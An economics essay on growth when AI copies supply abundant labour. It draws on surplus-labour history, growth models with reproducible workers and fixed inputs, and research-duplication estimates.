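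Once labour is that abundant, output is nearly proportional to capital, so it can grow only about as fast as capital does. If the stock of machines grows by 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, compared with less than three years at 30 per cent. The limit on output therefore rises as machines are added, at a pace that depends on how quickly factories can make them and how much of current output goes into building them. The supply of some inputs grows slowly whatever the price. A new mine, for instance, may take years to open.

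Human tasks are harder to expand, because high wages can draw people between occupations but cannot quickly create more people. High wages can, however, make automation worthwhile. If a machine can do a task but costs ten times as much as a person, no firm will use it until wages have risen tenfold relative to the cost of machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads this way as growth raises wages.

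Automation can replace people only in tasks that machines can do at some price. Jones and Tonetti say some tasks will probably need people for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5 per cent of tasks always required people, unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by about 3.6, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

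## What economies with surplus labour show about the value of an extra worker

Many poor farming countries have had far more workers than their land and machinery could keep productive, which makes them a real example of abundant labour and scarce capital. Basu's *A Theory of Surplus Labour* gives the usual definition: an economy has surplus labour, or disguised unemployment, if part of its employed workforce could leave without reducing total output. The unemployment is "disguised" because these people are busy all day, even though their work adds little.

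### Lewis's model

The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist W. Arthur Lewis. *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) describes countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica, where many family farms were so small that if some members found other jobs, the rest could cultivate the land just as well by working harder. Lewis saw the same surplus among dockers, porters and market traders, whose numbers could often be halved without reducing output. Custom also led employers to keep people they did not need, including in domestic service, which employed 16 per cent of the population of Barbados.

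Surplus workers still cost an employer something to hire. Suppose a family of five grows 1,000 kg of grain a year and shares it equally. The fifth member may add nothing to the harvest, but he eats 200 kg, and he will not leave for a job that pays less. Employers therefore have to pay at least the farm's average product per person, even if the marginal product of labour there is zero. Lewis observed that they usually had to pay at least 30 per cent more than this, partly because towns are expensive and factory life is regimented.

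A profit-seeking factory owner hires people only until the last worker's marginal product equals the wage, so many people are not hired. If he reinvests his profits in more machines, he can hire more people at the same wage. Growth then depends on how fast capital accumulates, and Lewis named capital and natural resources as the real bottlenecks. He thought a shortage of skilled workers would be temporary, since a country with enough capital could train them.

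India's planners applied this reasoning in their growth models. *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis* (Bhagwati and Chakravarty, 1969) explains that the model behind the First Five-Year Plan of 1951 made output proportional to capital and left labour out. The model behind the second plan also accounted for the need to manufacture machines. In that model, the long-run growth rate is the share of investment that goes to industries making capital goods, multiplied by the output those industries get from each unit of capital. If a third of investment goes to those industries and each unit of their capital yields 0.15 units of new equipment a year, growth approaches 5 per cent, however many people are looking for work.

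In Lewis's model, the surplus lasts until capital has caught up with the population. After this turning point, employers have to compete for workers and wages rise. Wages may also rise earlier. As people leave the farms, fewer people share the harvest, so those who remain eat better and expect higher wages before they will move. Food may also become more expensive, which forces factories to pay more and leaves them less profit to reinvest.

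### How a worker can add nothing when every hour counts

Lewis's account raises the question of why a family would do farm work that adds nothing. Sen (1966), in *Peasants and Dualism with or without Surplus Labor*, answered by distinguishing the worker from the hours worked. Suppose five people each work six hours a day on a farm, and the last of those 30 hours yields half a kilogram of grain. If one of them moves to town and the other four each work seven and a half hours, the farm still gets 30 hours of work and the same harvest. The fifth person's marginal product is therefore zero, even though the marginal product of an hour is half a kilogram.

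Whether the other four will really do this depends on how they feel about work and food. A longer day makes each further hour more tiring. With one person fewer to feed, each also has more to eat, so additional grain is worth less to them. Both changes give them a reason to stop before they reach 30 hours. In a simple version of Sen's model, where everyone in the family works and eats equally, a one per cent fall in the number of workers lowers output by ε per cent:

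ε = G(m + v) / (g + v + mG)

Here G, g, v and m are all elasticities. G measures how much output rises with hours worked, g how quickly the marginal product of an hour falls as hours increase, v how quickly the burden of another hour rises as the working day gets longer, and m how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

If m and v are both zero, ε is zero and the departing worker is completely surplus. If m and v are both 0.1, and G and g are both 0.5, ε is about 0.15, so losing a tenth of the workers reduces the harvest by about 1.5 per cent. If m and v are both 1, ε rises to 0.5, the same value it would have if the remaining workers did not increase their hours. Complete surplus is therefore a special case, and a small loss of output is more plausible.

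### The influenza test

Theodore Schultz doubted that even poor farmers wasted labour on this scale. In *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964) he used the influenza epidemic of 1918–19, which killed millions of people in India, as a test. If much of the farm workforce had been surplus, the survivors should have been able to sow as much land as before. Schultz compared 1916–17 with 1919–20, leaving out the epidemic year, when the monsoon also failed. He estimated that the farm workforce had shrunk by about 8 per cent and the sown area by 3.8 per cent. This implies that the elasticity of sown area with respect to labour was nearly 0.5, so he rejected the idea of surplus labour.

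Sen replied in 1967 that an epidemic removes workers differently from factory recruitment. Families tend to send away the members they can spare, but a disease may kill every adult on one farm and nobody on the next. The first farm's fields then lie empty until someone takes them over, so the sown area can fall temporarily even when neighbouring farms have plenty of surplus labour.

Later work with district records supports part of this reply. Dave Donaldson and Daniel Keniston found in *Dynamics of a Malthusian Economy* (2016) that survivors rapidly brought the vacated land into use and that yields did not fall. This does not show that the labour of those who died had been worthless, because the survivors may have worked more, as in Sen's model. James Fenske, Bishnupriya Gupta and Song Yuan found in *Demographic Shocks and Women's Labor Market Participation* that more women were working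 in 1921 in the districts with the most deaths, though mainly in services, and that the increase had disappeared by 1931. They see signs that widows needed the income and that wages had risen. Rising wages would count against Lewis's model, in which wages stay constant while there is surplus labour.

### Hiring a quarter of the men in a village

An epidemic also kills customers and destroys families, so it is a poor substitute for an experiment in which workers take jobs elsewhere. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, ran such an experiment in 60 villages in the Indian state of Odisha between 2014 and 2018. They offered factory jobs outside the village, lasting two to four weeks, to men who did casual day labour. In half the villages they hired an average of 24 per cent of the male workforce, choosing at random among the men who signed up. In the others they hired between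 one and five men. They then tracked the effects on everyone else in the villages.

Suppose ten men want work at the going wage but there are only five jobs. If four of the men leave, the remaining six can still fill all five jobs, so employers get as much labour as before and have no reason to pay more. If everyone who wanted a job already had one, the departures would push up wages and leave some jobs unfilled.

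The two patterns appeared at different times of year. Breza and her colleagues classed months as lean or semi-peak by how much paid work there was in the villages where they had hired almost nobody.

| Effect of the hiring | Lean months | Semi-peak months |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage in the village | no detectable change | up 5% |
| Total paid work in the village, excluding the factory jobs | no detectable change | down 22% |
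| Paid work of men who signed up but were not hired | up 38% | no detectable change |

In lean months, at least a quarter of the men's labour was therefore available without any loss of paid work in the village. In semi-peak months, each day of factory work displaced 0.28 days of local work, and some employers had to look for workers outside the village. The lean-month effects ended when the factory jobs did. In semi-peak months, wages rose and were still higher two weeks after the jobs ended, when the men who had remained in the village had less work than before.

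The 38 per cent figure is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 63 per cent. The data also do not rule out a lean-month wage rise of up to 1.9 per cent. But for a rise that small to explain the additional work, men would have to increase their labour by at least 6 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the wage, which Breza and colleagues consider implausible.

Most of the surplus labour was disguised as self-employment, as Lewis had supposed. Nearly nine in ten of the men who signed up had a household business, such as a small farm or a vegetable stall. When paid jobs opened up in lean months, self-employment among those left behind fell by 24 percent. The share of people who said they wanted work but found none, which is the usual survey measure, did not change because many of the men without jobs had been working for themselves.

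However, the experiment measured jobs and wages, not harvests. The hiring was too brief to reveal an effect on yields, and total labour on the smaller farms fell by 61 per cent in lean months, which may have reduced their output. The researchers counted a man as surplus if he wanted a job at the going wage and an employer would find him worth that wage in a job someone else held, which is different from having a zero marginal product. They also left out August and December, the months of peak planting and harvest, when an absent worker would probably have reduced a village's output most.

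In lean months, wages don't fall far enough for everyone to find a job. In the villages without large-scale hiring, the daily wage was about 250 rupees in both seasons. Custom is a likelier reason than workers' nutrition. In *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets*, Kaur (2019) surveyed workers and employers in two Indian states and found that both regard wage cuts as unfair and expect them to reduce effort. An older theory, among those Rosenzweig (1987) reviews in *Labor Markets in Low-Income Countries*, is that employers avoid cutting pay because badly fed workers get less done. That theory fits poorly with Odisha, where wages that had risen did not come back down, although the price of an adequate diet had presumably not changed.

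### How capital and techniques adjust

The surplus in Odisha appeared and disappeared within a year. Over decades, surplus labour can disappear permanently, although economists find it hard to tell when. Xiaobo Zhang and two co-authors argued in 2011 that China had passed the turning point at which its surplus labour ran out, because wages in poor villages in Gansu province had been rising faster since 2003, even in the slack season. Two years later, Mitali Das and Papa N'Diaye of the International Monetary Fund forecast that China would reach that point between 2020 and 2025.

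Immigrants from the former Soviet Union increased Israel's population by about 12 per cent between 1990 and 1994. Sarit Cohen and Chang-Tai Hsieh found that the wages of Israelis fell in the first two years while the return on capital rose. The higher return set off an investment boom, which Israel financed largely by borrowing abroad, and by 1997 wages and the return on capital were back to their initial levels. After a 12 per cent increase in population, it took several years to build up enough capital for the value of an extra worker to recover.

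Techniques can also change if alternatives are available. At the end of 1964 the United States ended a programme that had brought in nearly half a million Mexican farm workers each season. Michael Clemens and two co-authors (2018) found that farm wages afterwards rose no faster in the states that had relied on these workers than elsewhere. Tomato growers switched to existing harvesting machines that they had left unused while workers were plentiful, and farmers grew less of the crops for which no suitable machine was available. An economy that suddenly gains workers can move towards more labour-intensive techniques, as the workshop did.

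### Where AI copies differ from surplus workers

In all these cases, how much an extra worker added depended on the season, the equipment and the number of jobs on offer. Men who were surplus in one month were needed on the same land a few months later. An AI firm should expect its copies' marginal product to vary similarly, but several things that kept people in surplus do not apply to copies.

A farm family feeds its members whether or not they add to the harvest. Like Lewis's factory owner, a firm that rents computing power has little reason to keep a surplus, because it can shut down any copy that adds less than its running cost. But it has to notice the surplus first. Lewis described businesses with messengers sitting outside office doors, and the Odisha surveys missed men who were busy with low-value work. Copies that generate reports nobody needs may be just as hard to spot.

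Sen's mechanism also works differently for AI workers. People can work longer hours when a colleague leaves, but a copy that already runs around the clock cannot, so a firm that removes one copy from a fully occupied group loses all the work that copy was doing. But if the copies spend half their time waiting for data or test results, the firm could remove some without losing any output.

Copies also need no housing or schooling and no premium for moving to a town. When claims are scarce at the insurance firm, its copies can switch to other work within minutes, so a seasonal surplus should last only if they have no useful work anywhere. But copies do need chips and electricity, which could play the role of food in Lewis's model. If the number of copies grows faster than the supply of either, running them becomes more expensive and the profits available for investment shrink.

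The largest difference concerns the turning point. In an example Lewis gave, investing 3 per cent of national income equips one per cent more workers, so a country that invests 12 per cent can absorb workforce growth of 4 per cent a year. He noted that populations rarely grew by more than 2.5 per cent a year, so capital could grow faster than the workforce. But if copies made up most of the workforce and their number grew 4.6-fold each year, Epoch AI's figure for growth in the capacity to run agents, equipping each of them as well as Lewis's factory workers would take more than ten times national income every year. Capital would fall further behind the number of workers, and the turning point would move further away.

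## Whether workers that can be manufactured remove the labour constraint

Lewis's factory owner could invest his profits in machines but could not use them to produce more workers. When AI copies do the work, investors can increase both, by buying machines for the copies to use and chips to run more copies. Capital keeps falling further behind the workforce only if the number of copies grows at the same pace regardless of how much they add to output. Investors who see copies idle for lack of machines have a reason to build machines instead of adding copies.

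*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labour as an input that works like labour in production but accumulates like capital. Economists call an input reproducible if people can make more of it from current output. In standard growth models machines are reproducible and labour is not, so the returns to investment eventually diminish.

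Suppose an economy has 100 units of machines, produces 50 units of output a year and always invests a fifth of that output. Its workforce is fixed, and labour's output elasticity is 0.7. Ignoring wear and tear, its stock of machines grows by 10 per cent in the first year. By the time the economy has ten times as many machines, output has only doubled, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Investing a fifth of output then adds only 2 per cent a year to the stock.

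### When investment builds the workers too

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from the same production function, Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α), but let investment produce both L and K. Let X be the value of the whole stock of machines and machine workers, f the fraction of it that consists of workers, and c the cost of one worker. Leaving people out for the moment, L is fX/c and K is (1−f)X. Substituting these gives:

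Y = A · (f/c)^α · (1−f)^(1−α) · X = q · X

The two exponents on X add to 1, so output is proportional to the stock, and output per unit of stock, q, stays the same however large X becomes. With ten times the stock, the economy in the example produces ten times the output, and its stock still grows by 10 per cent a year. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find the same proportionality in a model with many tasks, once machines can do all of them. Adding people back changes little if they are perfect substitutes for machine workers, because their fixed contribution becomes negligible as X grows.

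Any technical progress then speeds up growth. If A improves by 2 per cent a year, so does q, and the growth rate rises from 10 per cent to about 20 per cent after 35 years and 40 per cent after 70. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Output is still finite at every date. It would reach infinity in finite time only if A improved faster as output grew, for instance because output funds automated research.

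Even if growth never slows, its rate may be low, because it depends on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If that much computing power can replace an average American worker, and the economy invests a fifth of its output, output in their model grows by 30 per cent a year without any technical progress. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates they cite, growth that fast looks unlikely at those prices.

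### Hanson's model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from 2001, made more cautious assumptions. In his main example, doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent:

Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

In this model, the inputs to production are ordinary computers, all other capital, and labour, which is the number of people plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. Technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. While intelligent machines are too expensive to use, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Once they are cheap enough to compete with people, it grows by 45 per cent a year and doubles every 18 months.

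The steady growth rate in this model is a fraction. Its numerator is the sum of technical progress, population growth and the fall in computer prices, with the last two weighted by the output elasticities of human labour and computers respectively. Its denominator is 1 minus the elasticities of all reproducible inputs. When machines take over the work, labour's elasticity of 0.25 passes to computers. The numerator then grows fivefold, because falling computer prices affect much more of production, and the denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.23.

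Most of the jump therefore comes from workers getting cheaper every year. If computer prices stayed constant, the same formula would give growth of 2.9 per cent before the change and 4.3 per cent after it. Making labour reproducible raises growth so little because Hanson assumes decreasing returns to all inputs together. With constant returns, the denominator would shrink to zero and growth would not settle at a steady rate.

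Hanson also considers jobs that only people can do, perhaps because customers value being served by a person. If these jobs keep an elasticity of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This mild slowdown depends on the Cobb-Douglas form.

### Adding an input that nobody can build

The human-only jobs could equally be land, mineral deposits or good sites for generating energy. Suppose such a fixed input starts with 5 per cent of income, like the land in the earlier example, and everything else, both copies and machines, multiplies by 1,000. In the Cobb-Douglas case output rises about 708-fold, so output per unit of reproducible input falls by 29 per cent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the fixed input and everything else, is 0.5, output is

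Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05)

where X and Y both start at 1. However large X becomes, output can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times its starting level.

| σ | Output with 10 times the reproducible inputs | Output with 1,000 times | Ceiling on output | Marginal product of reproducible inputs at 1,000 times, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 435 | 160,000 | 35% |
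| 1 | 8.9 | 708 | none | 71% |
| 2 | 9.3 | 906 | none | 95% |

After a tenfold expansion, output is still fairly similar across the rows. After a thousandfold expansion, it is 46 times as high in the last row as in the first. As with capital earlier, each unit of output needs a minimum amount of the fixed input when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, that minimum is a twentieth of the land used per unit at the start, whereas at σ = 1 the thousandfold expansion reduces land per unit to 1/708 of its starting level.

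The 5 per cent share measures only how much the fixed input matters at the margin today. It stays constant if σ = 1, but if σ = 0.5 it rises to 34 per cent after the tenfold expansion and 98 per cent after the thousandfold one, leaving landowners with nearly all income. If the stock initially grew by 10 per cent a year, investing the same share of output after the thousandfold expansion would increase the stock by 7 per cent a year at σ = 1 but only 0.2 per cent at σ = 0.5.

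In the Cobb-Douglas case, technical progress can keep growth going. Growth per person settles at the rate of technical progress divided by 1 minus the share of reproducible inputs. The same formula appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones. If only capital is reproducible and its share is 33 per cent, technical progress of 1 per cent a year produces growth of 1.5 per cent a year. If the reproducible share is 95 per cent, the same progress produces growth of 20 per cent a year, which is more than ten times as fast, although the fixed input still keeps growth from accelerating.

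It is hard to tell whether σ is near 1 for natural resources. Their share of income has not risen appreciably, which is consistent with σ = 1. But Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that energy and other inputs are poor substitutes in the short run and better ones in the long run. They infer that the share has stayed low only because people kept developing ways to get more out of each unit of resources. If so, a fully automated economy would eventually grow only as fast as its resource-saving technology improved.

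### What a copy earns

Suppose an hour of a copy's work adds $10 to output and costs $2 in chips and electricity. Firms profit by running more copies, so they add them until the gap closes. If chips are plentiful, the extra copies push the marginal product down towards $2. If chips are scarce, firms bid up the price of using them towards $10, and the chips' owners collect the difference. Either way, competition makes a copy's pay equal to its running cost. People who do the same work have to accept the same rate, because a firm won't pay a person more than it pays for copies that do as much.

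In Hanson's model, the running cost is the interest on the computer plus the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. With interest at 5 per cent and prices halving every two years, a $10,000 computer must initially earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later, a new one costs $5,000 and must earn only about $2,000 a year, so the wages of anyone competing with it have halved. People's total incomes can still rise if they own enough of the machines.

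*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a less bleak result for an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work and keeps growing. Wages stay positive, although labour's share of income falls towards zero. A worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her. If the computing power that could do an accountant's job would otherwise produce $30,000 a year, the accountant earns $30,000, however large the economy becomes. Some work that growth does not depend on, such as crafts or hospitality, may still be done entirely by people, but it pays less than it would cost to automate.

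Restrepo also argues that total wages must be at least as high as they were before any automation. If a small, representative group of workers left the automated economy and produced everything the old way, then with constant returns they would make as much per person as people did before. If they had been earning less than that in the automated economy, their leaving would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already put everyone to their best use.

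The argument fails if the group also needs land, because it then has to outbid the owners of copies for that land. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call constant returns to labour and computing power alone a strong assumption, and mention rare-earth minerals as an input that could still limit growth. They also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none. Today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could leave workers worse off.

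In Korinek and Suh's simulations, automating tasks while some essential ones still need people makes people scarcer relative to machines and can raise wages. When machines can do the last of those essential tasks, that scarcity disappears and wages collapse. Wages drop similarly in Restrepo's model if computing power is already abundant when the last of a worker's tasks becomes automatable. Wages can therefore end up higher than they would be without automation but still far below their peak.

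Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects a worse outcome. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited land kept wages near subsistence. Wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because people would starve and labour would become scarcer. If AI copies can replace people, wages could fall as low as the cost of a copy's energy, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but adds that people could live on other income.

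These disagreements depend largely on the fixed input and how fast technology improves. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a land share of 5 per cent, the thousandfold expansion lowers a copy's marginal product by 29 per cent, and the wage of anyone doing the same work falls with it. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the expansion takes about 35 years at the steady growth rate, and the better technology offsets the whole loss, so wages stay constant while output grows by 20 per cent a year. At σ = 0.5, the same expansion would cut the marginal product to less than a two-thousandth of its starting value, which is far too much for that rate of progress to offset.

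### How much room there is before the next constraint

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how far production could expand before land and energy ran short. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They calculated that sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and Trammell and Korinek put the figure above five thousand. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could extract far more of them.

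Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit of output kept using as much land and energy as it does today. At 30 per cent growth a year, that would take about 18 years. They think fixed inputs are unlikely to prevent growth from reaching that rate, but they don't rule it out.

Their figures measure how much land and energy exists, not how quickly anyone can put it to use. Barnett notes that doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and slow permits, while the world's computing power doubles every few years. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, China's catch-up growth held at about 10 per cent a year and peaked at 15 per cent, half the rate in their scenario. They expect AI to speed up construction as well.

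The ability to manufacture AI workers removes the labour constraint only if investors can manufacture what those workers need at a similar pace. Otherwise the constraint moves to whichever input grows more slowly. If an economy doubles its AI copies every year but expands its factories and power stations by 15 per cent a year, after eleven years it has about 440 times as many copies per factory as it had at the start. Each further copy then adds little output unless copies can substitute for factories.

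## How researchers duplicate one another's discoveries

Copies that have no factory to work in can still do research, perhaps on how to build factories more cheaply, though some of them will make the same discoveries. Economists describe the pace of technical progress with an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is the amount of research under way, and δ is a constant. The equation goes back to *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 1995), which modified Romer's model because that model's predictions did not fit the record of industrialised countries. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that λ is 1 and β is 0 in Romer's version. With those values, doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate.

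The duplication exponent, λ, describes how the pace of progress depends on the amount of research done at the same time. Doubling R multiplies the pace by 2^λ, so it doubles if λ is 1 but rises by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams (1997), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect. The duplication can be accidental, as when two people independently make the same improvement to inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent.

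The difficulty exponent, β, describes how past discoveries affect later research. If research effort stays constant, each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2^β. The value of β reflects two opposing effects, because earlier discoveries give researchers better tools and knowledge but also use up the easy finds. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares the second effect to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make researchers more productive, but not by enough to sustain the growth rate.

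Researchers who work one after another can read what their predecessors found, so they avoid duplication. They still face whatever hard problems remain.

### A hundred ideas

Suppose there are 100 ideas waiting to be found. Each researcher picks one at random, without knowing what the others are doing, and always succeeds in finding it. The chance that a given researcher misses a particular idea is 0.99, so the chance that n researchers all miss it is 0.99^n. On average, the number of distinct ideas they find is

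100 · (1 − 0.99^n)

A hundred researchers find about 63 ideas, 37 of them once and 26 more than once. If the same people had worked in turn and read one another's results, they would have found all 100.

| Researchers | Distinct ideas found | New ideas from one more researcher | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
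| 500 | 99.3 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | almost 100 | 0.00004 | 0.0004 |

The last column shows the output elasticity of research, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as researchers are added, so a constant λ can only be an approximation. If a laboratory measured λ as 0.95 with ten copies and assumed it would stay constant, it would expect 1,000 copies to find about 760 ideas, even though the pool contains only 100. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's equation to AI research but lets both exponents vary.

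The amount of duplication in this example depends on the number of researchers relative to the number of open ideas. With 10,000 ideas, 100 researchers would find 99.5 of them on average and rarely duplicate one another's discoveries. λ is therefore likely to be higher in a young field with many unexplored questions than in one where everyone is working on the same few problems.

Real researchers also don't choose at random. If half of the 100 researchers pick among the ten most exciting ideas and the other half among the remaining 90, together they find only about 48. They are almost certain to find all ten exciting ones, though, so they may lose a smaller share of the value than of the ideas.

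Uneven popularity can also produce a constant λ. Suppose the pool of ideas is endless and an idea's chance of being picked falls with the square of its popularity rank, so that the tenth most popular idea attracts a hundredth as many researchers as the first. The number of distinct discoveries then grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is about 0.5 at any scale. Most additional researchers pick popular ideas that others have already picked, but a few still pick new ones, however many researchers there are.

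In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, each unit of research produces a technique of random quality, which is useful only if it beats the best one so far. After 100 attempts, the next has a 1 in 101 chance of doing so. Most research in this model leads to nothing, but none of the waste comes from researchers working at the same time. An attempt is as likely to be the best whether a researcher makes it alongside a thousand others or years after them, so only the total number of attempts matters.

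If the chance of a technique's quality exceeding x is x^(−3), doubling the total number of attempts raises the best quality by about 26 per cent. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 3 in the idea production function. Diminishing returns can therefore be severe even without duplication. A firm would lose nothing by running all its copies at once in Kortum's kind of search, but with the 100 ideas it would do better to run some copies later.

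### Multiple discovery and scientific races

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each made a patent filing for a telephone on 14 February 1876 (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more.

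The historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with what would happen if 1,000 blindfolded men each reached for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two men would grab the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. These numbers are close to Merton's, and they come from the same calculation as the example with 100 ideas and 100 researchers, where λ is 0.58. The match is suggestive but weak evidence, because Merton's cases are not a random sample and historians disagree about when two discoveries count as the same. Long gaps between discoveries are also a problem, since someone who repeats a forgotten result decades later did not lose out to simultaneous work.

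Modern data give a more reliable picture of particular fields. Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn studied American patents and found that races between inventors were common, especially in information technology. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and normally deposit their results in a public database when they publish. Because the database keeps each deposit secret until its release, two teams that deposit the same structure before either deposit is released must have worked independently.

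Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.5 per cent less likely to publish. Their papers were 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal and received 20 per cent fewer citations. Losing hurts scientists less than one might expect, so they have little reason to avoid topics on which others are working. But citations are a reward to the author, and they don't measure how much the second paper added to knowledge. The figures also leave out teams that gave up early after hearing of a rival's success, because their wasted work never entered the study's database.

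Racing can also make the winning result worse. In a second study, Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and that scientists worked out those proteins' structures faster and less accurately. The pattern was weaker among research groups whose funding and careers depended less on publishing first. When several teams hurry to solve the same structure, other scientists may later have to redo the work more accurately.

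### Estimates of λ

None of this evidence gives a value of λ for the whole economy. To estimate it, economists compare research effort with technical progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that American research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the productivity growth produced per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. In computer chips, keeping up the usual pace of improvement took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

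These calculations set λ to 1, which attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. If λ were 0.5, the 23-fold increase in researchers would have had the effect of only a 4.8-fold increase without duplication, and growing difficulty would explain a decline by a factor of about 8.5 instead of 41. Bloom and colleagues said they chose 1 because a lower λ changes the size of the trend but not its direction, their measure of research spending already allows for differences in talent, and economists disagree on the right value. They also reported results for a λ of 0.75.

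Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that good ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. If so, productivity statistics understate what researchers discovered, and neither exponent explains the whole decline.

A later paper by Jones and Williams, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (1999), derives a rough lower limit for λ. Studies of American industries suggest that spending another 1 per cent of output on research raises productivity growth by at least 0.30 percentage points a year. Industry actually spent about 2.2 per cent of output on research, and productivity grew by 1.25 per cent a year, an average of 0.57 points for each per cent spent. Dividing the marginal effect by the average gives a λ of about 0.5. The true value may be higher, because official statistics miss a good deal of research. It may be lower if industries with better prospects spend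 more on research, since their growth would then make research look more productive than it is.

Other methods give lower figures. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates and found an average of 0.2, along with some evidence of publication bias. At 0.2, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 15 per cent. Most of the older estimates that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists are below 0.5. Several rely on patent counts, which Jones and Williams distrust because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

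Low estimates for people may partly reflect problems that AI copies don't share. When a government doubles its research budget, some of the money goes into higher salaries, and some of the new recruits are less able than existing researchers. Both effects look like duplication in the data. Sequeira and Neves did find higher estimates in studies that measured research by labour. An extra AI copy is exactly as able as the last one. But copies of one model may tend to choose the same ideas, which would make duplication worse than among people.

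### Why growth data reveal the ratio and not λ

Suppose research effort grows by g_R per cent a year and technology by g_A per cent, both at a steady rate. Dividing the idea production function by A shows that technology's growth rate is δ · R^λ · A^(−β). For this to stay constant, the rise in R^λ has to offset the fall in A^(−β) exactly, so λ · g_R = β · g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

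This ratio, r, is the returns to research, meaning the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 fits those growth rates, but so does a λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.73.

Although these combinations fit the past equally well, they disagree about what would happen if research effort suddenly rose 1,000-fold and stayed there.

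| λ | β | Immediate increase in the pace of progress | Time for technology to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 1,000-fold | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 32-fold | 3 years |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 4-fold | 16 years |

At the old growth rate, doubling would take 49 years. The past offers little evidence about which row is right, because research effort has never jumped like this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year and predicts that AI will make it grow much faster.

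In principle, small departures from steady growth could separate the two exponents. But in the American data, research effort and productivity rose together closely, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data equivalent to about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Taken literally, that estimate means that researchers help one another by working at the same time. But the data are also compatible with heavy duplication, and even with a λ of zero, at which the number of researchers would make no difference.

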